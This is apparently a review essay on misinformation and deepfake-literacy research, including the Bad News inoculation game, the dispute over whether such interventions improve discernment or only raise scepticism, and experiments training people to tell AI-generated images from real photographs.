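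This is the pattern of blanket distrust, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's response bias, the three groups did not differ significantly. The extra doubt was significant only when they analysed individual answers, treating one person's eight answers as if they came from separate people. Since some people lean towards "fake" on everything, that method tends to make a result look more certain than it is. The art video had nearly as large an effect as the fake news video, and its group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Any reminder of what AI can produce may slightly increase doubt, even without any mention of disinformation.

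Participants' written comments were less ambiguous. Most of those who had watched the fake news video reported feeling scared and no longer knowing "what to believe". Participants who said they were unfamiliar with generative AI were also more likely to call news false than those who knew it, by about seven percentage points on the same rough conversion, which is larger than the effect of the video. Knowing the technology may make it less alarming, or people who use it may simply differ in age and habits. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports an apparently opposite pattern for fake news, in which people more familiar with it were more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20) but hardly more accurate (correlations below 0.12). Neither finding comes from an experiment on familiarity, so neither can establish its effect.

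Older efforts against misinformation have a record similar to that of warnings about AI. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022. Participants read posts in an imitation Facebook feed and then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. The researchers also wrote a version of each approach that they hoped would cause less general doubt. The reworked tips, for example, taught people to spot political bias instead of fake news.

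In the United States, fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points, and most of the other messages reduced it by 0.14 to 0.27. Four of the six messages also increased doubt about true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points. A fact-check that focused on the claim instead of the person who made it reduced false beliefs in the United States without significantly increasing doubt about true claims, but in Poland the same kind of fact-check increased that doubt by 0.16 points, as much as any message there. In Hong Kong, no message had a significant effect on either kind of claim, possibly because the sample was younger.

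Only the American fact-checks significantly widened the gap between how accurate people thought true and false claims were. In Poland, news coverage that mentioned misinformation without saying how common it is narrowed the gap. Most of the messages did not change trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions. People can evidently doubt a particular claim more without trusting these institutions less.

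Hoes and colleagues contacted the American participants again a week later and found that all the effects, useful and harmful, had disappeared. If the fall in credibility among the German participants faded as quickly, both the hopes and the fears about a single demonstration are exaggerated. Repeated exposure could have a different effect. Tulin and colleagues found a slight lean towards "fake" across their whole sample, and they suggest that years of warnings in the news may have produced it.

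In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes an experiment in which written information and interactive games both helped people spot deepfakes of politicians. Written information is cheap and fools nobody, so if it works as well as a game, organisers have less reason to build anything elaborate. But a higher score on deepfakes alone could also come from people doubting all media more.

### Whether the deception adds anything

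No experiment appears to have compared a reveal directly with a plain warning, so the case for fooling people first rests on indirect evidence. The strongest comes from the advertising research, in which people took the lesson more seriously after seeing proof that they had been fooled than after a warning.

The same argument suggests that a reveal could do more harm than a warning. If the experience makes a lesson stick, it will do so whichever lesson people take from it, and the usual deepfake demonstration teaches them little except that they were wrong. Neither Ternovski and colleagues' warning nor Tulin and colleagues' video included advice on how to check a clip, and in both cases people became more doubtful without becoming more accurate. A reveal that ends with "you were fooled" would probably do no better.

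Comparing the German experiment with the Canadian one cannot settle the matter. They measured different things in different countries, and the Canadian video had its small effect on people who had just watched a lesson in making fake news. The German control group is slightly more informative. Its members also answered questions about fakes, and their opinion of media did not fall, so the subject of fakes alone did not cause the loss of credibility. But they did not get a warning like Ternovski's, which might have lowered their opinion.

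Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could randomly assign people to watch nothing, read a warning, fall for a deepfake and then learn the truth, or fall for a deepfake, learn the truth and then practise a method of checking. Everyone would then judge the same new clips, mostly genuine, that day and again a month later. If the people who had fallen for the deepfake caught more fakes than those who had read the warning, without mistaking more genuine clips for fakes, the deception would be justified. If both groups simply became more doubtful, organisers should prefer the warning, which costs less and does not require them to mislead their audience. The practice group matters because a demonstration may only make people willing to learn how to check clips, without teaching them how.

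### Advice that points towards reliable news

Most advice on misinformation describes what fakes look like, and the evidence on it is mixed. Tips like Facebook's for spotting false news have improved people's ability to tell true political stories from false ones in several countries, and the improvement has lasted for several weeks, longer than any effect Hoes and colleagues saw. For health news, though, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* shows a result closer to general doubt. Someone who doubts accurate news about cancer may miss a screening or a treatment, so wrongly doubting a story does much more harm there than with most headlines.

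Altay, De Angelis and Hoes took the opposite approach in 2024. Their tips, as Tulin and colleagues describe them, reassure people that most news stories are reliable, especially when a headline is informative and credible. The reasoning follows from Pfänder and Altay's finding that people lean towards doubt. They argue that if readers reject too much true news, interventions should concentrate on raising trust in reliable information.

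Another reason to expect advice about who published a story to stay useful longer than lists of flaws is that it does not depend on anything in the picture. Looking for strange hands or impossible shadows helps only while fakes still have them. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do no better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human-made content. A forger can copy a broadcaster's logo, but a reader can check the broadcaster's own site.

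Telling people that fakes are rare does not reliably prevent distrust. In one of their reworked messages, Hoes and colleagues added to news coverage a statement that misinformation is not widespread. This version increased doubt about true claims as much as the ordinary coverage did, by 0.13 points in the United States. More than a third of participants failed a question about what their message had emphasised, so many of them may not have noticed the addition. The researchers suggest that giving an actual number for how common misinformation is might work better.

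Organisers could also include genuine clips. *The news we use*, a review of the headlines that psychologists use in experiments, describes a study by Altay and colleagues in which the share of fake headlines ranged from 17% to 83%. Participants who saw more fakes trusted the media less. They were no better at telling real headlines from fake ones, but were more confident that they could. A demonstration made up entirely of fakes exceeds that range. Adding genuine clips would make the sample more representative but viewers somewhat less vigilant. In another experiment in the review, people who saw 80% real headlines were worse at detecting the fake ones, and people who saw 80% fake headlines were worse at recognising the real ones.

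## The Bad News game and the dispute over what it teaches

Unlike a tip sheet, the free browser game Bad News teaches people to recognise manipulation by having them practise it. The game belongs to the inoculation tradition that McGuire began, and people have played it more than a million times. Researchers have tested it repeatedly but disagree about whether it makes players better at judging news or only more suspicious of it.

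### What players do

In Bad News, the player runs a fake news site and tries to attract as many followers as possible. The game shows posts in the style of Twitter and offers choices, such as which of several false stories to share. Meters track followers and credibility, and a player whose credibility falls to zero loses. Over six levels, the player learns to impersonate people, stir up emotions, turn groups against each other, spread conspiracy theories, discredit opponents and troll, which means provoking outrage for attention. Players earn a badge for each technique, and the game takes about 15 minutes.

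Two other games are closely related to Bad News. In Harmony Square, the player is a secret operative who disrupts a peaceful community during an election campaign. Go Viral! takes about five minutes, covers only COVID-19 misinformation, and has the support of the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization.

In all three games the player does the deceiving and knows from the start that the stories are false, so there is nothing to reveal at the end. This avoids the ethical problem of misleading an audience, but it also leaves out what worked best in the advertising research, which was proof that the volunteers themselves had been fooled. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, write that setting up a fake news site should reveal vulnerability to manipulation. But the game's imaginary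 followers are the ones who fall for the stories, and a player could easily finish still thinking that only other people are gullible.

The game also gives players constant feedback, through its meters and badges, on how well they manipulate others, but the original version gave them no feedback on whether they could tell a true headline from a false one.

### The first results

The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who helped to create the game, published the first large test of it in 2019. They built a voluntary survey into the game that asked players to rate the reliability of the same five headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing. The researchers invented three of the headlines to illustrate techniques from the game. The other two were true, and reported that Donald Trump wanted a border wall with Mexico and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019.

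Among about 14,000 respondents, ratings of the fakes fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true headlines fell by no more than 0.04. Roozenbeek and van der Linden hoped the game could work as a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation, and the results looked like calibrated skepticism.

The survey had no comparison group, so a follow-up experiment in 2020 randomly assigned 198 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. Everyone rated 21 headlines before and after playing, and trust in the fake headlines fell more among the Bad News players. The researchers also collected ratings of three true headlines but did not report them in their article. In 2021, an overlapping team also left the true headlines out of its main analysis. As Wixted's example of the face-memory test shows, results for fakes alone cannot show whether players got better at spotting fakes or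 just became more doubtful of everything.

### How an ROC curve separates skill from suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed the data from five articles on Bad News and Go Viral!, this time including the true headlines. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which extends signal detection theory from yes-or-no answers to ratings.

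A rating from 1 to 7 does not show where a person would draw the line between real and fake, so the analysis uses every possible cutoff. If only a rating of 1 counts as calling a headline fake, the person catches a few fakes and wrongly doubts hardly any genuine headlines. Raising the cutoff one step at a time, up to 6, increases both the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine headlines doubted. Plotting the first share against the second at each cutoff gives six points on a curve. Someone who can't tell fakes from genuine headlines gets a straight diagonal, because the two shares rise equally. The better the person's judgment, the further the curve bows away from the diagonal. If a person becomes more suspicious without gaining skill, the points move along the same curve.

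The area under the curve measures skill as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a player gives two true headlines ratings of 6 and 4, and three fakes ratings of 5, 3 and 2. The true headline is rated higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83. If the player lowers every rating by one point after the game, the area is still 0.83, but a researcher who looked only at the fakes would report that the player found them one point less reliable.

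Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured suspicion separately, on an index from −1 to +1 that rises as people rate more headlines as false. The table shows the average scores for some of the groups they re-analysed.

| Group | Skill before | Skill after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 survey (13,564 people) | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 experiment (96) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
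| Tetris, 2020 experiment (102) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, more ambiguous headlines (480) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, less ambiguous headlines (480) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 survey (1,771) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the 2020 experiment, Bad News players became clearly more suspicious, but their small gain in skill, from 0.73 to 0.75, was not statistically significant. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, that gain is a rise in d′ from about 0.87 to 0.95, roughly a fifth of the improvement from the hypothetical demonstration A.

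Pooling all the groups, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that skill rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the two games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or nothing, but the difference was not significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 standard deviations in the first group and by 0.16 in the second, a significant difference.

Their title claims more than these figures support. The test statistic they report implies a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference in skill, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of nearly 0.4. The re-analysis therefore shows that the earlier studies had not demonstrated an improvement, which is a serious criticism, but it does not show that there was no improvement.

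### Famous truths and invented fakes

Players' ability to tell real headlines from fake ones did improve in the 2019 survey, slightly, but the sample was large enough to make the improvement clear. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The real ones were about Brexit and the border wall, which players had been hearing about for years. Players gave them an average reliability of 6.10 out of 7 before the game, and 15 minutes of play was unlikely to change that much. The fakes were more ambiguous, including one that said a salary dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. If the game had made players suspicious of everything uncertain, they would have lowered their ratings of only the fakes, and so would have looked more discerning.

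The 2020 experiment used less famous true stories, such as a report that overnight television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Before the game, participants rated their reliability at 4.57 on average. They gave true headlines the top rating about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 survey. With these headlines, the gain in skill nearly disappeared, and ratings of the true stories also fell. Researchers found the same pattern in another experiment when they swapped two sets of headlines between players. Suspicion rose for the more ambiguous set and hardly changed for the other.

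The tests also probably make the game look more effective than it is, because the researchers wrote many of the fake headlines themselves to illustrate the techniques it teaches. Real misinformation isn't written for that purpose. In a separate experiment with 282 Americans, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues used a larger set of true and fake headlines that had circulated online. Bad News neither improved participants' ability to tell them apart nor made participants more suspicious. This is disappointing for the game's supporters, but it also weakens the case that the game does harm, since the extra doubt may depend on the artificial headlines too.

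The makeup of the tests may partly explain the doubt. The 2020 experiment had 18 fake headlines and three true ones, so participants could have learned during the test that "unreliable" was usually the right answer. But the tests of Go Viral! had equal numbers of each and players still became more suspicious, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Alternatively, the game may teach its lesson well, but the lesson may not separate true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an analysis of six reputable American newspapers that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19, and headline writers often use emotional language. A player who has learned to notice polarisation and emotional appeals will find them in honest journalism too. Sagarin and colleagues' rule about experts avoided this problem because it applied to exactly the advertisements they wanted people to resist.

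### Telling players when they are right

Leder and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, responded by changing the games. In six experiments, they added an exercise after play in which people judged true and false headlines and learned whether each judgment was correct.

In the first experiment, 191 participants rated 12 headlines, played Bad News and then rated 12 different headlines. Half of them got feedback on the second set, including an explanation of any manipulation technique in each headline. A week later everyone rated the original set again without help. Compared with those who had only played the game, the feedback group rated the fakes about half a standard deviation less reliable and the true headlines about one standard deviation more reliable. The feedback had covered other headlines, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

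The second experiment, with just over 300 people in the United Kingdom, compared different kinds of feedback. Participants told only "correct" or "incorrect" got better at rating both true and fake headlines. Those who also had to name the manipulation technique, and could read about it again, got better at recognising true headlines. Their improvement on fakes was too small to be statistically reliable, even though techniques are the game's main subject. A third group saw the ideal answer as an extreme rating, 1 for fakes and 7 for true headlines. This group changed most, but Leder and colleagues admit that the feedback rewards black-and-white thinking.

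The other four experiments took place inside the public versions of the games. The table shows how players' average ratings changed on the 7-point scale.

| Game and condition | Fake headlines | True headlines | Gap between true and fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square, no feedback (257 people) | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square, feedback (302) | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News, no feedback (960) | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
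| Bad News, feedback (930) | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |
| Bad News, feedback, second headline set (419) | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Bad News, feedback, third headline set (882) | −0.16 | +0.36 | +0.51 |

Without feedback, Harmony Square produced an almost textbook case of blanket distrust. With feedback, players trusted true headlines more than they had before playing. They also doubted the fakes less than players without feedback did, so most of the benefit came from restoring confidence in true news. The feedback probably encouraged this directly, because players who called a true headline misleading got a warning against being too sceptical and a reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

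The gap between average ratings makes the improvement in Bad News look larger than it was. In an ROC analysis by Leder and colleagues, players who got feedback in Harmony Square improved by 0.39 standard deviations, but the three Bad News groups improved by only 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19. One of the two smallest improvements was not statistically significant. The feedback did reduce the unwanted suspicion, which was about half as large as without feedback in the first Bad News comparison and absent in the other two groups.

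These four experiments were not randomised. The developers switched the feedback on and off in different months, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. None of the six experiments gave people the feedback without the game, and the feedback exercise might work as well alone. Leder and colleagues reply that few people would volunteer for a bare headline quiz, whereas the games attract players who enjoy them. That is a sensible reason to keep the game, but as a way of attracting people to the lesson.

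### Whether a small loss of trust matters

Leder and colleagues also call the critics' claims of harm hyperbolic. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had warned that less belief in true news could have devastating consequences, such as people rejecting evidence about vaccines. Leder and colleagues argue that a reader who lowers a true headline's rating from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still finds it very reliable, and that nobody has shown that a humorous game makes people abandon established facts. They also cite research on regions of the United Kingdom that linked lower uptake of COVID-19 vaccines to belief in fake news but not to disbelief in real news.

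The argument that the changes are small applies to both true and fake headlines. In Harmony Square without feedback, ratings of true headlines fell by 0.36 points and ratings of fake ones by 0.38. If the first fall is too small to count as distrust of real news, the second is too small to count as protection against fakes. The vaccine research does give a reason to care more about belief in fakes, at least for health, though it compares regions and cannot show causation. But people see far more true news than false, so a small rise in doubt about true news affects many more items.

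The best evidence for Leder and colleagues' position is that their remedy, a few minutes of feedback, reversed the loss of trust in true headlines. The original game's effect on players was therefore not deep or hard to prevent.

### A second attempt in India

Iyengar, Gupta and Priya had earlier found a gain from Bad News without any feedback. They tested 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities, whose skill improved by 0.45 standard deviations even in an ROC analysis. But the study had no comparison group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so players would have seemed to improve if the second set happened to be easier. The game might also have worked better outside the Western countries where most of the research took place.

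In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian nationals, using the same headlines. Half of the participants saw the two sets in the original order and half in reverse, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out. Neither skill nor suspicion changed significantly. Average skill was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Those who saw the original order did not improve either, but became slightly more suspicious.

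This result casts doubt on the earlier gain but does not fully explain it. If the second set had been easier, people who saw the sets in the original order should have seemed to improve too. The headlines were also older by then, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel, while most participants in the original study came through colleges. Their study was large enough to reliably detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, but not the gain of 0.06 found in a study of Swedish pupils. Each test had only two true headlines, which is a weak basis for judging how people treat true news.

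Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that players fail to improve because the game gives little practice in recognising true news and relies on explicit rules. In a related experiment, people told true headlines from false ones better than chance even when they said they were guessing or following intuition. Practice with many examples and immediate feedback may train that kind of intuition better than a list of techniques, as it has for AI-generated images.

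### Why the syntheses disagree

Two recent syntheses of many experiments reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint drawing on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, concluded that inoculation and media literacy lessons did not improve this ability and made people more likely to call information false.

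The totals are similar, but the samples are very different. All 33 of Simchon and colleagues' experiments tested inoculation, while the preprint also covered many other approaches, including reminders to think about accuracy, payment for correct answers and writing letters to elderly relatives. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 participants in its main analysis had received inoculation alone. An extended analysis included 2,711 such participants and another 1,466 who had received inoculation and feedback.

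The main analysis estimated that inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14, so a small improvement is well within the range. The estimate for added suspicion was 0.10, with a range from 0.01 to 0.21, which barely excludes zero. The preprint is therefore much weaker evidence against inoculation than one would expect from a study with 30,530 participants.

The scoring method may also have mattered. To calculate d′, the preprint had to convert ratings into "true" or "false" answers. On scales with a midpoint, it treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Across the whole analysis, 28% of participants were lost. Studies of Bad News normally use a 7-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, so the rule probably removed many of their participants, especially the unsure ones, whose judgments an inoculation seems most likely to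 change.

The two analyses also differ in how small a gain they could detect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reduced each group to a single before-and-after change and compared eight groups of players with five comparison groups, which left wide uncertainty. Simchon and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates an average effect while letting the effect vary between experiments. With 33 experiments, they could detect a much smaller gain. "No significant improvement" in the first analysis and "consistent improvement" in the second may both describe a real gain too small to matter much in practice.

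The results on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Videos may cause less suspicion than games do, which would make an average over both look better than the result for Bad News alone. The choice of headlines may also explain the difference. If many of the experiments used famous true stories, pooling their results would still exaggerate the gain in skill and hide the added doubt. Feedback also complicates the comparison, because players are much less suspicious after a game with a feedback exercise than after the same game without one.

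Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Van der Linden co-created the game and co-wrote Simchon and colleagues' synthesis, while Higham co-wrote both the critical re-analysis and the Indian study. The most useful independent evidence is therefore a 2023 experiment by Graham and colleagues, which shares no authors with either group's work. In that experiment, some of the 353 Canadian undergraduates played Bad News and the rest did not. The game produced no significant gain in skill (p = 0.70) but clearly increased suspicion (p < 0.001). On present evidence, the original game without feedback probably makes players somewhat more doubtful and at best slightly more skilled. The case for inoculation in general is stronger than the case for this game.

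### How quickly the effects fade

Whatever players learn, they seem to lose it fairly soon unless they are tested again. In the 2021 experiments on Bad News, one group of players kept their lower ratings of fakes for 13 weeks, but they had also rated headlines one week and five weeks after the game. In the next experiment, nobody was tested between the day of the game and a follow-up nine weeks later, when the effect was negligible. The re-analysis found the same pattern for suspicion, which lasted when people took repeated tests and had disappeared after nine weeks when they did not. The groups were small, with 54 to 60 people each.

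Leder and colleagues later described experiments in which the effects faded quickly unless people completed a rating task right after the intervention. They concluded that the task strengthens memory and is best seen as part of the training.

Participants in a study rate headlines afterwards, and this gives them practice that may prolong the effect. An audience that watches a deepfake and its reveal normally gets no such practice. Published results may therefore overstate how long the effects of a single demonstration last, both good and bad. Among the American participants in Hoes and colleagues' study, both had disappeared within a week.

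### Inoculation in an Instagram feed

A field study from January 2026, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, appears to contradict this pattern. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues made a 19-second video that warned viewers about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to a terrifying cancer. They ran it as an Instagram advertisement in February 2025, reaching 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom.

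Between one and ten days later, the researchers placed a one-question poll in users' feeds. The poll showed another invented headline and asked whether the headline used "fearmongering" or "false dilemma." Among 403 people who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 who had not, a difference of 21 percentage points. In a new poll five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, a difference of 22 points.

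An effect lasting five months in an ordinary social media feed would be remarkable. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that one simple technique is easier to remember than six. The advertisement was also cheap, at $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared.

The two groups may have differed before anyone saw the video, though. Instagram does not allow random assignment, so the researchers reserved people born in April, July and October for the comparison group, which is a reasonable substitute. But in the other group they polled only people who had watched at least half the video, 12% of those it reached. People who sit through an advertisement about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject, or more familiar with words like "fearmongering". That kind of difference would not fade, so it would produce the same gap in February and July. Fewer than 1% of the people polled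 answered, which could also have made the groups differ.

An earlier YouTube trial that did assign people at random found a smaller improvement, about 5% to 10%, in recognising manipulation techniques within a day of seeing similar videos. Its result is probably a better guide to what a short video can do.

The poll also tested only whether viewers could name a technique, and fearmongering is easier to name just after watching a video about it. Recognising a technique is different from knowing whether a story is true. In a 2024 paper by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, inoculation made people better at judging accuracy only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. The Instagram poll had no genuine headline, so a viewer who had come to see fearmongering in every alarming story, including an accurate report of a disease outbreak, would have answered it correctly.

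## Training people to tell AI images from photographs

Lessons on spotting AI images can be tested with both real photographs and fakes, whereas the Instagram poll did not test both real and fake headlines. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested short lessons this way on 1,200 Americans. They report that the lessons made people up to 13 percentage points better at spotting AI-generated images while maintaining their trust in real ones. If so, training can improve people's judgment without making them distrust images in general.

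### Five short lessons

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five lessons or to a control group that went straight to the test. One lesson gave written descriptions of five kinds of error common in AI images: bad anatomy such as merged fingers, an over-polished look, unworkable objects or garbled text, impossible shadows and reflections, and scenes that are socially or historically unlikely. Another lesson paired these descriptions with example fakes, including a man whose reflection holds his toothbrush in the wrong hand. A game used the same examples, giving players 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture and ten points for finding it.

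The feedback group judged five photographs and five fakes without any cues, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The remaining group read a paragraph explaining that image generators learn from millions of pictures and then produce new ones from a written request.

Everyone then judged 15 images, five real and ten fake, and said whether they would share each one on social media. Half of the fakes had gone viral. The photographs came from Flickr and matched the fakes in theme. Two weeks later, participants judged a second set of 15. Half of the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order. The researchers analysed data from 1,112 people in the first test and 764 in the second.

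| Lesson | Fakes recognised, at once | Photographs recognised, at once | Fakes, two weeks later | Photographs, two weeks later | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 68.0 |
| Written cues | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 81.0% | 72.8 |
| Cues with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 72.4 |
| Error-spotting game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 82.7% | 68.2 |
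| Ten judgments with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% | 84.9% | 74.2 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% | 67.8 |

Only the written cues and the cues with examples significantly improved people's ability to recognise fakes. The paragraph about generators made little difference, so the gains probably came from knowing what to look for rather than from a reminder that AI images exist. After two weeks, the advantage of the cues with examples had shrunk from 13 points to 5, and no group did significantly better than the control group.

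Geissler and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, this time registering their predictions in advance. The cues with examples again raised recognition of fakes by about 13 points, from 68.5% to 81.1%. This time a statistically significant advantage of nearly 9 points remained two weeks later.

The effect on sharing was weaker. In the first experiment, the control group would have shared 14.7% of the fakes that they had recognised as fake, compared with 6.3% after the cues with examples, 7.7% after the game and 8.8% after the explanation of generators. But every group would have shared roughly a quarter of the fakes that they had mistaken for photographs, which are the ones most likely to mislead others. The reduction in sharing recognised fakes had disappeared after two weeks and did not recur in the second experiment. Willingness to share real photographs did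 not fall significantly in either experiment.

### The lesson that most resembles a reveal

The feedback lesson comes closest to a deceive-then-reveal demonstration. A participant who mistook a fake for a photograph immediately saw a red box explaining the mistake, and the answer button shook. Unlike the audience for a staged deepfake, participants knew that some of the images might be fake, and they also learned when they had wrongly doubted a photograph.

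The feedback lesson had little effect on accuracy. Participants recognised 60.0% of the fakes, against 61.3% in the control group, and the two groups were almost equally accurate on photographs. The second experiment gave much the same result. In the first experiment, the feedback group was the most confident, at 74.2 against 68.0 for the control group, though the difference was not quite significant. Geissler and colleagues write that the explanation of generators raised confidence without improving accuracy, but in their figures the group given that explanation was slightly less confident than the control group, and their description fits the feedback group instead.

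Ten judgments may be too few for people to learn much from feedback. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) gave 501 people feedback after each of 32 real or fabricated speeches. Accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, which would be about one point after ten. Feedback had an advantage in the manipulation games, where it restored players' trust in true headlines, because the players had just learned a set of techniques to apply.

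### Whether trust in photographs really held up

Geissler and colleagues decided in advance that a change of less than five points in accuracy on photographs would be too small to matter. In the first experiment, they couldn't rule out a larger change for any lesson. For the lesson that gave cues with examples, the plausible range ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. Under their own plan, such a result was inconclusive, yet they count it as support for the prediction that the lessons would not make people more sceptical. Each person judged only five photographs per test, which makes the estimates imprecise.

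In the second experiment, the game clearly made players worse at recognising photographs. They recognised 74.8%, against 83.3% in the control group. Converting the group averages into d′ gives a rough estimate of how much of each lesson's effect was a change in skill.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised, second experiment | Photographs recognised, second experiment | d′, first experiment | d′, second experiment |
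|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| Written cues | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Cues with examples | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Error-spotting game | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Ten judgments with feedback | 69.2% | 85.0% | 1.26 | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 71.8% | 80.2% | 1.37 | 1.43 |

In the second experiment, the game raised recognition of fakes by nine points, but players were no better than the control group at telling fakes from photographs (measured by d′). They had only become more likely to call any image fake, which is general distrust. The game's design may have encouraged this, since every picture in it contained an error and players raced a clock to find it.

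The cues with examples improved skill in both experiments, but it is less certain how much they increased doubt about genuine pictures. Based on the first experiment's figures, a person looking at a feed of 1,000 pictures with 50 fakes would catch six or seven more fakes and doubt 38 more genuine pictures. Based on the second experiment's figures, the person would catch about six more fakes and doubt only two more genuine pictures.

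### Two experiments in which tips made people doubt real images

Geissler and colleagues contrast their results with two studies that found a loss of trust. In the first, *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025), 1,012 Americans rated 40 headlines with pictures from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half were true stories with real photographs, and half were false stories with AI images. One group first read tips on spotting AI images by their abnormal details, incoherent text, and sharp foregrounds against blurry backgrounds. Another group read general tips adapted from Facebook's advice on false news, and the control group read nothing.

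| Tips | Average belief in false headlines | Average belief in real headlines | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| About AI images | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in true and false headlines by about half a point each. The tips about AI images lowered belief in true headlines just as much and in false headlines more. People who read the AI-image tips therefore became slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, but also more doubtful overall. The improvement might have been larger if more of the fakes had contained the flaws described, since only half had any.

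In the second study, *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025), 237 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated. They saw three rounds of 32 faces, half real and half from the generators StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, with a lesson before each of the last two rounds. One group studied flaws in fake faces, such as mismatched earrings and blotchy skin. Another looked at real faces and then at a fake that combined their features. The rest did both.

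Across all groups, recognition of fakes rose from 52% to 71% after the first lesson, while recognition of real faces fell from 64% to 59%. Skill at telling the two apart, measured by d′, still roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8. The second lesson did not improve it further, and recognition of real faces fell again, from 59% to 54% in the group that studied only flaws and by about one point in the other groups.

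In an exploratory analysis of 101 people, Chen and colleagues found that the fall was steepest among those who started out good at the task. Those who studied only flaws went from recognising 75.8% of real faces to 53.7%, while those who saw how fakes combine real faces went from 77.7% to 71.9%. Some decline would be expected in anyone selected for a high first score, but that applies to every group. The study had no untrained group, so tiredness may account for part of the loss.

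### Why the experiments disagree

Chen and colleagues blame the extra doubt on the lack of real faces in the flaws lesson, because people who study only fakes never learn what ordinary irregularities look like in a genuine photograph. Geissler and colleagues' results partly support this. Their feedback group, the only one whose lesson included photographs, recognised the most photographs immediately afterwards in both experiments, although the margins were small. But their cues with examples showed only fakes and barely reduced recognition of photographs in the second experiment. Chen and colleagues' other two groups did see real faces, yet after the first lesson they recognised 57% and 62% of them, below the average of 64% before any training. Adding photographs to a lesson is easy and sensible, but it probably won't prevent all the extra doubt.

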